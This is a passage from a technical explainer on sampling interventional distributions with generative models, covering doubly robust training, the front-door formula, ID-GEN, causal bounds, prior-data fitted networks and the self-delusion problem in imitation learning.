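The disadvantage of weighting is that rare combinations get very large weights. Suppose doctors treated 99% of severe cases but only 1% of mild ones. We would expect five treated mild cases among the 1,000 patients, each with a weight of 100. These five people would represent half the population, and a different outcome for any one of them would change the estimated recovery rate by 10 percentage points. A common estimate of how many equally weighted records would be about as informative as a weighted sample is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a record's weight. By this measure, the 500 treated patients in the original example are equivalent to 320 equally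 weighted records, but with the more extreme treatment habits they would be equivalent to about 20. An image generator trained on such data would be trained repeatedly on the same few pictures and might copy them.

### Combining the weights with an outcome model

Weighting requires a correct model of P(x | u), while drawing the confounders requires a correct model of P(y | x, u). *Doubly robust* methods use both models and give the right answer if either is correct. *DoubleGen* applies this idea to the training loss of a generative model:

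1. Split the records in half. On each half, estimate the weights 1/P(x | u) and train an outcome model that generates Y from x and u.
2. For every record in the other half, whatever its value of X, use the outcome model to generate an outcome under X = x, and compute the loss on that outcome.
3. If the record really has X = x, add its weight times the difference between the loss on the real outcome and the loss on the generated one.
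4. Train the final generator to minimise the average.

If the outcome model is right, the differences in step 3 average to zero, so wrong weights add no bias. If the weights are right, the weighted losses on generated outcomes cancel the losses from step 2 on average, leaving only the weighted losses on real outcomes.

We can check this with recovery rates in place of losses. Suppose the outcome model predicts that 70% of treated mild patients recover, when the true figure is 90%. Suppose the wrong weights are 2 for everyone, as if doctors had ignored severity.

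| Estimated recovery under treatment | Right weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Both, with the right outcome model | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Both, with the wrong outcome model | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The wrong outcome model alone would give 0.55. When both models are wrong, their errors multiply. For mild patients, the weight is 2 instead of the correct 5, a relative error of −0.6, and the outcome model is off by 0.2. Mild patients make up half the population, so the total error is −0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.06. Two small errors therefore have very little effect, but two large ones can still give a poor answer.

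The main test in *DoubleGen* uses the earlier example of smiling celebrities. In the training set, 56% of the smiling faces wear lipstick, compared with 47% of all faces. The table gives the distance between the generated faces and the target, computed from the features of a face-recognition network. Training on smiling faces without correction scores 1, and lower is better.

| Auxiliary models | Outcome model alone | Weights alone | *DoubleGen* |
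|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Outcome model wrong | 1.90 | – | 0.86 |
| Weights wrong | – | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Both wrong | – | – | 1.01 |

The wrong models were trained on data with too many dark-haired people. Using one wrong model does little damage, but using two cancels the benefit, as expected from the theory.

The samples can't be checked against real photographs of the same celebrities all smiling, because none exist, so a second experiment, on Amazon reviews, uses an artificial intervention with known probabilities. Without correction, a fine-tuned language model with a billion parameters generated far too few reviews about books. *DoubleGen* fixed this and reduced the error in the distribution of star ratings from 0.36 to 0.17 on the paper's scale. Correct weights alone reduced it to 0.05, so adding an outcome model does not always help.

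### Editing samples instead of generating them from scratch

The conditional and interventional distributions mix the same components in different proportions, so a method can start from conditional samples and correct only what is wrong with them. In *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations*, Dance, Orbanz and colleagues (2026) train a network that gradually moves recorded outcomes until they follow the interventional distribution. They prove that any feature of the outcome that is independent of the confounder given X has the same distribution before and after the move. In their example, photographs of women include too many blondes compared with the whole dataset, so the network mostly has to change hair colour and can leave the rest of the face unchanged.

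This example also shows that the formula does not always produce an intervention. Hair colour does not cause a person's sex, and sex may well influence hair colour, for example through dyeing. Dance and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relationship may be unclear in such cases. They use the formula to give both sexes the same mix of hair colours, which may be desirable for fairness even if setting a person's sex would not have that effect.

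*Sampling Interventional Distributions with Orthogonal MMD Flow* (Bozkurt, Dance and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids training a generator for each intervention. The method uses a *kernel*, a function k(y, y′) that is large when two outcomes are similar. For any point y, the average of k(y, Y) over outcomes Y drawn from a distribution measures how much of that distribution lies near y. With a suitable kernel, these averages determine the distribution. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a distance between two distributions based on the difference between their averages.

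The method estimates the averages for the interventional distribution as a weighted sum over recorded outcomes, Σᵢ vᵢ k(y, yᵢ). With inverse weighting alone, vᵢ in the illness example would be 5/1,000 for each treated mild patient, 1.25/1,000 for each treated severe patient and 0 for everyone else. Bozkurt and colleagues also include an outcome model. Apart from random sampling error, the result's error is then at most the product of the errors in the two auxiliary models.

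The method generates samples by moving a set of points, usually recorded outcomes with X = x, in small steps. Each point moves towards regions where the interventional distribution has more mass and away from the other points, so they don't all gather in one place. As the MMD approaches zero, the points come to resemble a sample from that distribution. The MMD can fall at every step without approaching zero, so the proof of convergence needs a further assumption about how the points move. For images, the points are compressed codes that a fixed decoder turns into images.

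On coloured digits and celebrity faces, the new method was 11 to 42 times as fast as the method of Dance and colleagues, counting both preparation and sampling. The speedup came entirely from preparation, which took 2 seconds on the faces instead of 2.5 to 8 hours. Sampling the faces took longer, at 699 seconds instead of about 25. At these speeds, the older method would become faster overall after 14 to 43 batches of images. The new method's samples were closer to the target pixel by pixel. On a standard measure of realism, however, one version of the older method did slightly better on faces, and inverse weighting alone did as well as the doubly robust version.

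### Wrong graphs, omitted confounders and missing cases

All these methods depend on a correct causal graph. Suppose someone reverses the arrow between illness and treatment, as if treatment caused the illness. A sampler that follows this graph sets "treated" first and then draws severity from P(u | x), so it gives a recovery rate of 0.50 instead of 0.65. *CausalGAN* warns that a model with wrong arrows can have correct conditional distributions but wrong interventional ones. The opposite mistake is to treat an effect of X as a confounder. If doctors measured severity after the treatment had begun to work, drawing severity from P(u) would erase the part of the benefit that comes from reducing severity.

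Some arrows are disputed even in well-studied systems. *Causality-Encoded Diffusion Models for Interventional Sampling and Edge Inference* examines 11 proteins in human immune cells, for which a network compiled from the literature differs from one learned from data. The paper's test for an arrow is to train a model without it and check whether the real data show more dependence than the model's samples. Of four disputed arrows, the test found evidence for only one, which is missing from the literature network. The test assumes the directions of the arrows are correct, and a negative result does not prove that an arrow is absent.

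Doubly robust training does not protect against an omitted confounder, even if both auxiliary models are perfect for the recorded variables. In the celebrity photographs, a red-carpet event might make both smiling and make-up more likely. The labels describe the person, not the occasion, so none of these methods could fully correct for the event's influence.

Finally, the data may contain no cases with a particular combination of x and u. If doctors never treated mild patients, we couldn't learn from the records how those patients respond to treatment. The recovery rate if everyone were treated could then be anything from 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, if no mild patient recovered, to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7, if they all did. Weighting makes the problem visible, because the weights of the treated patients would add up to only 500 instead of 1,000. A neural network trained to estimate P(y | x, u) would produce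 an outcome for treated mild patients anyway, with no sign that its training data included none.

The women with mustaches in *CausalGAN* are an example of this. The paper's guarantee requires every combination of labels to have a positive probability, but the training data contain no women with mustaches. The faces look plausible because the network combined features it had learned separately, but the data contain no photographs that could confirm it did so correctly. With many confounders, missing combinations are unavoidable. The 31 attributes in *DoubleGen*, if each is a yes-or-no label, allow about 2 billion combinations, but there are only 162,770 training images. The models therefore rely on the assumption that similar people have similar outcomes.

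We can sometimes avoid the problem by asking about a more limited intervention. Bozkurt and colleagues' method also covers interventions that change how often each kind of case receives x, instead of setting X to x for everyone. If doctors have never treated mild patients, we cannot learn from the records what would happen if doctors treated everybody, but we can learn what would happen if they treated every severe patient and still no mild ones.

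## What can be done when the shared causes are hidden?

All the methods in the previous section need records of the confounders. When these are missing, data on the other variables sometimes still determine the interventional distribution, and we can sample from it by chaining ordinary conditional models. In other cases, the data only narrow the answer to a range, and getting a single answer requires extra information, such as a measurement related to the hidden confounder, or assumptions about which causal models are likely.

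### The front-door formula

Suppose the records in the illness example don't show how ill the patients were but do include a test for an enzyme, and the treatment works only by switching that enzyme off. The enzyme is off (S = 1) in 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones, whatever their severity, and having it off raises each patient's chance of recovery by 0.20. The treatment therefore raises the chance of recovery by (0.75 − 0.25) × 0.20 = 0.10, as before.

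If X affects Y only through a recorded variable S, and the hidden causes of X and Y do not affect S, then Pearl's *front-door formula* gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σₛ P(s | x) Σₓ′ P(x′) P(y | x′, s)

where x′ runs over all the recorded values of X.

The formula combines the effect of the treatment on the enzyme with the effect of the enzyme on recovery. Severity does not affect the enzyme, so for the first effect P(s | do(x)) = P(s | x). The second effect is confounded, because patients whose enzyme is off are more likely to have had the treatment, and treated patients are sicker. This backdoor path, S ← X ← U → Y, runs through the treatment, which is recorded. The inner sum is therefore ordinary backdoor adjustment, with the treatment in the role of the confounder.

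| Recovery rate | Enzyme on | Enzyme off |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated patients | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Treated patients | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Average over P(x′) | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Half of the patients get the treatment, so the last row is a plain average of the two above it. The formula gives 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.65 with treatment and 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.55 without. Both are correct, although the calculation doesn't use severity.

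To turn the formula into a sampler:

1. Draw s from P(s | x), where x is the chosen treatment.
2. Draw x′ from the recorded treatments, ignoring x and s.
3. Draw y from P(y | x′, s).

We use x′ to give the outcome model the population's mix of severe and mild cases. If we used x again in step 3, the samples would be conditional, with a recovery rate of 0.50 under treatment.

*Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect Estimand* (Rahman, Jordan and Kocaoglu, 2024) gives a medical example in which X is an image and Y is a text. A doctor makes a diagnosis from an X-ray and writes a report based only on the diagnosis. Hospitals differ in both the artefacts on their X-rays and the style of their reports, so the hospital is a hidden shared cause. A model that learns to write reports directly from X-rays may rely on the correlation between artefacts and style,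 and do worse at a new hospital. In the front-door sampler, one model produces the diagnosis from the X-ray, and another writes the report from that diagnosis and a second X-ray picked at random from the archive.

The formula fails if X also affects Y other than through S. If the treatment also raised the recovery rate by 0.05 without involving the enzyme, the true recovery rates would be 0.70 and 0.55, but the formula would give 0.675 and 0.575. No one can detect this mistake from records of X, S and Y alone, however many there are, because every joint distribution of the three fits the front-door graph. A hidden cause that determines X can produce any dependence of Y on X that a direct arrow from X to Y could produce.

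The records must also contain every value of S together with every value of X, which is difficult when S is a long text. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) studies people who choose between language models. The user's hidden state affects both the choice of model and the outcome. The model affects the outcome only through the text it generates, and that text depends on the input, not on who is asking. This resembles the front-door graph, but two models will rarely write the same long text, so usage logs alone would lack most of the combinations that the formula needs. The paper instead identifies the effect with a randomised experiment and simulated outputs, and uses the logs only to make the estimates more precise. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell note in *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) that researchers use the front-door setting much less often than backdoor adjustment.

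### Chaining conditional models with ID-GEN

Many other graphs with hidden confounders allow an exact answer. Shpitser and Pearl's ID algorithm covers all of them. It takes a causal graph that marks which variables share hidden causes, and either finds a formula for P(y | do(x)) in terms of the observational distribution or reports failure. Evaluating the formula requires tables of probabilities, which are infeasible for images.

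Rahman and colleagues replace the tables with generative models. Their method, ID-GEN, follows the steps of the ID algorithm. It drops variables that do not affect Y and splits the rest into groups linked by hidden causes. If no hidden cause links X to a group, setting X has the same effect on the group as conditioning on X, so ID-GEN trains ordinary conditional models for that group. In some graphs, it must first carry out part of the intervention by generating an artificial dataset in which one variable is set. It then trains the next models on that dataset.

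ID-GEN trains all the models before it samples anything, connects their inputs and outputs, and then samples the variables in causal order. Finishing one group before starting the next would not work. In one of the paper's graphs, X affects W₁, W₁ affects W₂, and W₂ affects Y. Hidden causes put W₁ and Y in one group and W₂ in another. Sampling W₂ requires W₁, and sampling Y requires W₂, so neither group can be finished first.

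Rahman and colleagues prove that ID-GEN can sample from every identifiable interventional distribution, including those that also condition on another variable. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The causal model is *semi-Markovian*, which means that the graph has no cycles and that hidden causes may link the recorded variables.
2. The user has the correct graph, including the hidden links.
3. Every combination of values has positive probability.
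4. Each trained model samples from the correct distribution.

Real networks meet the fourth assumption only approximately, and the theorem does not say how their errors build up along the chain.

The main test uses coloured pictures of handwritten digits and a graph for which neither backdoor adjustment nor the front-door formula works. A picture W₁ determines a label W₂, which records the digit and one of two colour groups. The label determines a second picture X, which is red or green, and X determines the digit in a third picture Y. One hidden cause affects W₁ and determines the colour of Y, and another gives W₁ and X similar line thickness.

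Holding the label fixed blocks the path from X through W₂ and W₁ to the colour of Y. But W₁ is a collider between the two hidden causes, so holding its effect W₂ fixed makes them correlated and opens another path. ID-GEN instead draws W₁ from the records, sets W₂ independently of it, and has a diffusion model generate X and Y from both. The resulting artificial dataset has no open backdoor path between X and Y, so a second diffusion model can learn to generate Y from X and W₂.

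When X is set to a red digit, all six colours of Y should be equally likely. The table shows the results for two colours and the TVD over all six.

| | Green | Magenta | TVD from the correct colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distribution | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Plain conditional diffusion | 45% | 2% | 0.27 |
| Diffusion model that ignores hidden confounders | 27% | 7% | 0.29 |
| ID-GEN | 24% | 11% | 0.13 |

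Rahman and colleagues report 0.54, 0.58 and 0.25 because they do not halve the sum of differences. ID-GEN removes more than half of plain conditioning's error, but the colours are still uneven. The second diffusion model used the arrows between the pictures but assumed no hidden causes, and it did no better than plain conditioning.

Not all newer image generators use this approach. Dance and colleagues, for example, leave the front-door case to future work. Other recent methods, described below, do not require the data to determine a single answer.

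### When the data do not determine the answer

If X affects Y directly and the two also share a hidden cause, with no other variables recorded, ID-GEN stops and reports failure. The data still rule out some answers. In the illness example without the enzyme test, half the patients got the treatment and 50% of them recovered. Let r be the unknown recovery rate that the other half would have had with treatment. Then

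P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × r

Since r can be anything from 0 to 1, the recovery rate with treatment is between 0.25 and 0.75. By the same reasoning, the recovery rate without treatment is between 0.35 and 0.85, so the effect of the treatment is between −0.60 and 0.40. These limits are called Manski bounds. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, the bounds on the effect are always 1 apart and include zero, so they can't show on their own whether a treatment helps.

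Xia and colleagues find such ranges by training neural causal models, the networks built to follow a causal graph. They fit two of these models to the same records with the same graph. One model's loss also rewards a high value of P(y | do(x)), and the other's rewards a low value. The weight on this reward starts high and falls during training, so that fitting the data matters more at the end. If the two models still give different values after training, the records and the graph do not determine P(y | do(x)).

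Xia and colleagues prove that this test is correct given unlimited data and perfect training. In practice, the networks' outputs never match exactly, so the user must decide how large a difference to tolerate. Xia and colleagues tried tolerances of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 on eight graphs, and the effect is identifiable in four of them.

Training a model several times from different random starting points cannot replace this search. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* trained a causal image generator this way on coloured digits with a hidden confounder. The answers clustered around one value, even though the Manski bounds allowed a much wider range. The spread between runs would therefore have greatly understated the uncertainty.

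The paper's method represents the hidden confounder as one of a fixed number of clusters. It varies how uncertain the model is about which cluster each image belongs to. This produces a family of models that fit the records about equally well but generate different images under the same intervention. In the tests on digits and celebrity faces, the predictions varied within the Manski bounds, but the method is not guaranteed to find the whole range.

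*Sensitivity analysis* narrows the range by assuming a limit on the strength of the hidden confounding. For example, we might assume that r is within 0.10 of the treated patients' recovery rate of 0.50. The recovery rate if everyone got the treatment is then between 0.45 and 0.55, which excludes the true value of 0.65. If we allow a difference of 0.30, the range is 0.35 to 0.65, which just includes the true value. We cannot determine from the records which limit is right, but we can calculate how much confounding it would take to change a decision.

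*Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) applies sensitivity analysis to a normalizing flow, a type of generative model. The flow transforms treatment and outcome into normally distributed variables, and the user assumes a correlation ρ between these variables to represent hidden confounding. Training the flow with different values of ρ shows how the estimated average effect of the treatment changes with ρ.

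### Proxies and instruments

A *proxy* is a recorded variable that carries information about a hidden confounder. Adjusting for a proxy as if it were the confounder usually removes only part of the bias. Suppose a blood test identifies severity correctly in 80% of both severe and mild cases, and its errors are unrelated to treatment or recovery. Among patients who test severe, 94% of the treated but only 50% of the untreated really are severe, so the two groups remain quite different in severity even when the test result is held fixed.

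If we know how accurate the test is, we can correct for its errors. Among treated patients who recovered, 58.4% test severe. If a share p of them are severe, we expect a share 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) to test severe. Setting this equal to 0.584 gives p = 0.64. Repeating the calculation for each combination of treatment and recovery gives the recovery rates of severe and mild patients, which we can then average over P(u) as usual.

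| Use of the blood test | Apparent effect on recovery |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | −0.20 |
| Treat it as the true severity | −0.12 |
| Correct it, assuming 90% accuracy | −0.06 |
| Correct it, using the true 80% accuracy | +0.10 |

Three of the four analyses suggest that the treatment does harm, including one that corrects for the test's errors but assumes a slightly wrong accuracy for the test. All the shares it calculates are between 0 and 1, so nothing in the records shows that the assumption is wrong. Data from more patients would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

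*Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) develops a neural version of this correction, called SPICE-Net. A network learns to generate the proxy from the treatment and the outcome. Its last layer is fixed in advance, so the earlier layers have to reconstruct the hidden confounder, up to a one-to-one change of scale. The method then draws samples of the reconstructed confounder and adjusts for them. As in the blood-test example, this works only if the assumption that makes the effect identifiable holds and the model of how the proxy arises is correctly specified.

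Another approach is to learn a substitute for the confounder as part of a causal generative model. *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) describes DeCaFlow, which does this with normalising flows, but notes that the method works only with certain types of variable, such as continuous treatments.

Another approach uses an *instrument*, a recorded variable that affects X, affects Y only through X, and shares no hidden cause with either. In the earlier example of two drugs, distance to the pharmacy was an instrument. Stith and colleagues explain that an instrument generally narrows the effect to an interval, and that getting a single value requires assumptions about the form of the equations. A common one is that the hidden confounder adds the same amount to the outcome whatever the treatment. *Flow IV* (2025) builds generative models for this setting, using flows that allow the noise terms of treatment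 and outcome to depend on each other.

### Networks trained on simulated interventions

In an invented world, we can simulate both the records and the intervention. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, use this to train a network that estimates effects without a causal graph. Do-PFN is a *prior-data fitted network* (PFN), a transformer that takes a whole dataset as input and makes predictions about it without any further training. Each round of its training has five steps:

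1. Draw a random SCM, with its own graph and equations.
2. Simulate a set of observational records from it.
3. Simulate new cases, recording each case's characteristics z before treatment.
4. Choose a treatment x for each new case at random, and simulate the outcome y under do(x).
5. Give the network the observational records, z and x, and adjust its weights to reduce −log q(y | do(x), z, records), where q is the probability it assigns to the simulated outcome.

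Training repeats this for millions of SCMs. The network has only 7.3 million parameters and took 48 hours to train on a single graphics card. It handles only treatments with two values.

Robertson and colleagues prove that this loss brings the predictions as close as possible, on average over the invented worlds, to the true interventional distributions. The ideal network would therefore return

Σ P(M | z, records) P(y | do(x), z, M)

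where the sum runs over the causal models M. Each model's prediction counts in proportion to how common the model was in training and how well it fits the records. If several models fit equally well, the prediction is a mixture of their answers.

The main experiments use 100 simulated datasets for each of six kinds of causal graph, including backdoor and front-door graphs and one in which a hidden confounder makes the effect unidentifiable. Do-PFN predicted interventional outcomes significantly better than ordinary prediction methods. One of these methods was a network that Robertson and colleagues trained on the same invented worlds to predict observational outcomes, so the improvement over it came from training on simulated interventions. Do-PFN also performed about as well as methods that were given the true graph.

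The network also outperformed the other prediction methods when the effect was unidentifiable. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the records can contain evidence that makes some causal models more likely than others. The network's predictions were more spread out in this case, and its intervals contained the true outcome about as often as they should. For identifiable effects, the intervals were slightly too wide.

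This calibration depends on the test worlds resembling the training worlds. In the two-screen example, suppose 90% of real pairs were like model A, where a coin sets both, and the rest were like model B, where X sets Y. The correct average answer would be 0.9 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. A network trained on equal numbers of each would still output 0.75, however many recorded flips it received. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that their results come mainly from synthetic data, and that Do-PFN's performance depends on how well the invented models capture real ones. Their two tests with real records, on smartphone sales and law students, also compared Do-PFN's answers with simulated outcomes.

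### Successors to Do-PFN

Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, object to training one network on every kind of graph. Even when we know that a graph makes the effect identifiable, training worlds that fit the same records but break the graph's assumptions still influence the prediction. Ma and colleagues prove that the estimate is then not guaranteed to converge to the true effect unless the errors from those worlds happen to cancel out. Their alternative, CausalFM, trains a separate network for each setting, using only worlds in which the effect is identifiable.

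| Error in estimated effects | Backdoor | Front-door | Instrument with two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | 0.586 | 1.274 | 0.523 |
| CausalFM | 0.515 | 0.847 | 0.422 |
| Best conventional method | 0.563 | 0.889 | 0.427 |

CausalFM's lead over the conventional methods is small compared with the variation between datasets. Its lead over Do-PFN is much larger in the front-door setting, where knowing the graph is especially valuable. But a CausalFM user has to choose the right setting, and a wrong choice would give a confident wrong answer. Do-PFN's wider predictions are more appropriate when the graph is unknown. A later system, Use What You Know, is trained on unrestricted worlds but accepts whatever the user knows about which variables affect which.

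The invented worlds used for training can bias the results even when every confounder is recorded. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) finds that they can lead these networks to expect very little confounding. This can happen, for example, when a generator picks the rules for treatment and outcome independently, because the covariance in the gap formula then tends to be small. The bias may persist as the dataset grows.

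Their correction uses the same idea as doubly robust training. In an extreme case, a network ignores severity and predicts a recovery rate of 0.50 for every treated patient. The true rates are 0.40 for treated severe patients and 0.90 for treated mild patients, which differ from the prediction by −0.10 and 0.40. Weighting each treated patient by 1/P(x | u) gives both groups their population share of one half, so the average error is 0.5 × (−0.10) + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.15. Adding this to 0.50 gives the correct rate of 0.65. Melnychuk and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the corrected estimates and their uncertainty approach those of standard statistical methods as the data grow. The correction needs P(x | u), so it does not help with hidden confounders.

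*Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to return lower and upper bounds on the outcome of an intervention when there are hidden confounders. The user supplies the dataset and a number Γ. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, Γ limits how much the distribution of the hidden confounder can differ between the treated patients and the whole group. This difference, between P(u | x) and P(u), separates conditional from interventional samples.

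The effect in a randomly drawn SCM is known but the bounds are not, so Javurek and colleagues compute them for training. They maximise or minimise the predicted outcome, with a penalty for violating the limit on confounding, and vary the penalty to cover different values of Γ. Once trained, the network computes bounds for new questions orders of magnitude faster than methods that repeat the optimisation each time.

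They considered having the network predict a distribution for the effect itself, as Do-PFN does for outcomes, but rejected the idea. They argue that the data contain no information about where the true effect lies within the bounds, so the shape of any such distribution would come entirely from the invented worlds. Stith and colleagues likewise point out that only interventions can reduce this part of the uncertainty.

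A simulator can generate the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train networks to predict the two outcomes together. Chance events that affect the patient in both cases partly cancel when one outcome is subtracted from the other, which makes the treatment effect easier to learn. If each outcome has a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is 2 − 2ρ, which is 2 if the outcomes are independent but only 0.2 if ρ = 0.9.

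With this change, Do-PFN's average relative error in estimating average effects fell from 0.89 to 0.31 on a set of partly simulated benchmarks. On the six kinds of graph from the original Do-PFN experiments, a score that penalises both wide intervals and missed outcomes improved by 55–77% for Do-PFN and Use What You Know. Results for a third system, CausalPFN, were mixed. Its original version did better on the six kinds of graph, partly because the changed version needed a coarser grid of possible values to predict two outcomes with a similar amount of computation.

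Interventional samples need only the distribution of each outcome separately, so joint training helps only by making them more accurate. Predicting how much a particular patient would gain also requires the correlation between the two outcomes, which even a perfect randomised experiment cannot measure, since each patient gets only one treatment. The networks infer this correlation from the invented worlds that fit the records. Danisman and colleagues warn that two equally capable networks can favour different causal models that fit the same data. They recommend judging such networks by how well they represent uncertainty, as well as by the accuracy of their best guesses.

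## What goes wrong when a model treats its own actions as evidence?

A generative model trained on records of an expert at work can imitate the expert by sampling an action, adding it to the history and then sampling what comes next. In the records, each action is evidence about what the expert knew. An action that the model picks without that knowledge provides no such evidence, but when the model conditions on the action, it draws the same inference as if the expert had chosen it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

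### The prize-or-frog problem

Their smallest example has two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the box someone opens, and o what they find. An expert who knows θ always opens the box with the prize. We train a model on records of a and o, but not θ.

The expert opens each box half the time, so a model that imitates the expert picks one at random. If it picks box 1, it predicts the prize with certainty, because the expert in the records opened box 1 only when the prize was there, so P(θ=1 | a=1) = 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was there. When the choice is treated as an intervention, it isn't evidence of where the prize is, so P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = ½ and the chance of finding the prize is also ½.

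Once the box is open, its contents are real evidence. The two ways of updating on them are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The intervention removes the factor P(a | θ), the expert's rule for choosing a box, which is the assignment mechanism here. If the model finds a frog in box 1, the second formula correctly puts the prize in box 2. The first gives zero for both boxes, because the expert never finds a frog.

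### Why failures can increase confidence

Ortega and colleagues also consider a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. The model doesn't know which arm is best.

Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. This result is three times as likely if some other arm is best, so it should count against arm 3. But the expert pulls arm 3 six times as often when it is the best arm. A model that conditions on its own pull combines the two factors (6 × 1/3 = 2) and doubles the odds of arm 3 relative to any other arm. The probability it assigns to arm 3 being best rises from 0.20 to 0.33 after a failure. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, that probability falls to 0.08.

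Each further failure on arm 3 doubles the odds again, so failures never count against an arm that the model keeps pulling. In two of three simulated 20-round games, the conditioning model mostly pulled a wrong arm. In the final five rounds of its three games, the intervening model chose the best arm in 14 of 15 pulls.

To choose its next action correctly, the model should sample from P(next action | do(past actions), past observations). It can do this in two steps:

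1. Draw a value of θ from the interventional posterior, the second formula above.
2. Act as the expert would if that value were true.

This is *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for choosing between options while learning how good they are. It picks a hypothesis with the probability the evidence gives it, acts as if that hypothesis were true, and updates only on the results of its actions. Ortega and colleagues derive the method from the do-operator and note that its behaviour converges to the expert's under broad conditions. In this game, the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time, so the method converges to that rate too.

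### Self-delusion and ordinary confounding

Self-delusion has the same mathematical structure as the illness example. The hidden θ influences both the action and the outcome, and conditioning on the action replaces P(θ) with P(θ | a). Ortega and colleagues call θ a confounder, but in a footnote they describe self-delusion as "unrelated" to observational confounding. The work they cite there concerns a different failure, in which models rely on incidental features of their observations, such as the background of a picture.

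Self-delusion is distinctive because the right calculation depends on who chose the action. If we watch the expert open box 1, we should be certain that it holds the prize, but not if the model opens it. When one history contains both kinds of action, the model must condition on the expert's actions and intervene on its own. The error can also build up, because a wrong belief about θ affects the model's next action, which the model then treats as further evidence.

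Language models face this problem with every word they write. Suppose a user writes the first and third words of a text and the model writes the second. The model should sample the fourth word from P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃), because the second word is not evidence about what the user knows or wants. If each word has two possible values, there are 8 three-word texts but 4³ = 64 histories, because each word can come from either the user or the model.

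*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model then treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and builds on it in the sentences that follow.

### Factual and counterfactual training signals

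A network can learn to treat its own actions as interventions if an expert comments on its behaviour during training. Each round of Ortega and colleagues' procedure starts with a new θ, which the expert sees and the network does not. The following steps then repeat:

1. The network gives a probability for each action the expert might take next.
2. The expert names the action they would take, and the loss is −log of the probability the network gave it.
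3. The network samples its own action from its probabilities. Only this action enters the history.
4. The environment responds to the network's action, and the loss is −log of the probability the network gave that response.

The loss in step 2 is the *counterfactual* signal because it concerns an action the expert would have taken but nobody took. Step 4's loss concerns something that happened, so it is the *factual* signal.

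This works for the same reason a randomised trial does. The network chooses its actions without access to θ, so they add no information about θ beyond the earlier observations. The conditional and interventional distributions are then equal, and ordinary training learns the correct distribution. In the prize-or-frog problem, the network opens boxes at random, finds a frog half the time and learns to predict the prize with probability ½. The expert's answers must stay out of the history because they would reveal θ.

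Recordings cannot replace the expert. If the expert opened box 1 in a recording and the network opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Another recording in which the expert opened box 2 won't help, because the prize was in a different place. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence has this problem. Ortega and colleagues conclude that training from recordings needs assumptions about the hidden variable, and in 2021 they left open how to build these in.

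If the model can act in the environment, it can also learn from its own attempts without an expert. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. Ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and five change at random. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so their last flip always opens the lock. A small transformer trained on these games had to guess the five random positions, but it predicted success as if it knew them.

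Douglas and colleagues then retrained the model on its own games, with failed attempts labelled as failures. They measured the gap between its predictions and the true chance of success by KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Retraining made the predictions much more accurate, reducing the gap from 1.39 to 0.18, but it hardly improved the model's guesses, which opened 17.1% of locks compared with 16.3% before.

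Some recent training methods for language models also use a teacher with hidden information. In *self-distillation*, a copy of the model sees the correct answer and advises the original model on the original's attempts. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the student minimizes a common training loss by matching the teacher's advice averaged over the hidden information. *PAST* (2026) proves that this average can be useless even when the teacher is perfect. In its example, an answer is a string of T bits and is correct if all the bits are the same. The teacher sees a random bit and writes it T times, so it always succeeds. Its advice averaged over the hidden bit is a coin flip at every position, so a student that already guesses at random learns nothing.

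In this case, treating its own actions as evidence would help a model. A model trained on the teacher's finished strings would choose the first bit at random, infer the hidden bit from it and repeat that bit to the end, so the string would always be correct. The inference is false, but it does no harm because the bits only have to match one another, whereas in the prize-or-frog problem the choice has to match a fact about the world.

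### World models and bears

A *world model* predicts the results of actions so that an agent can plan. It can go wrong in the same way if its data omit what the agent saw when it acted. In the forest example of Rezende and colleagues, the data include the agent's actions and reward (1 for hugging a teddy, −0.5 for hugging a grizzly, 0 for running away) but not which of the two equally likely bears the agent met.

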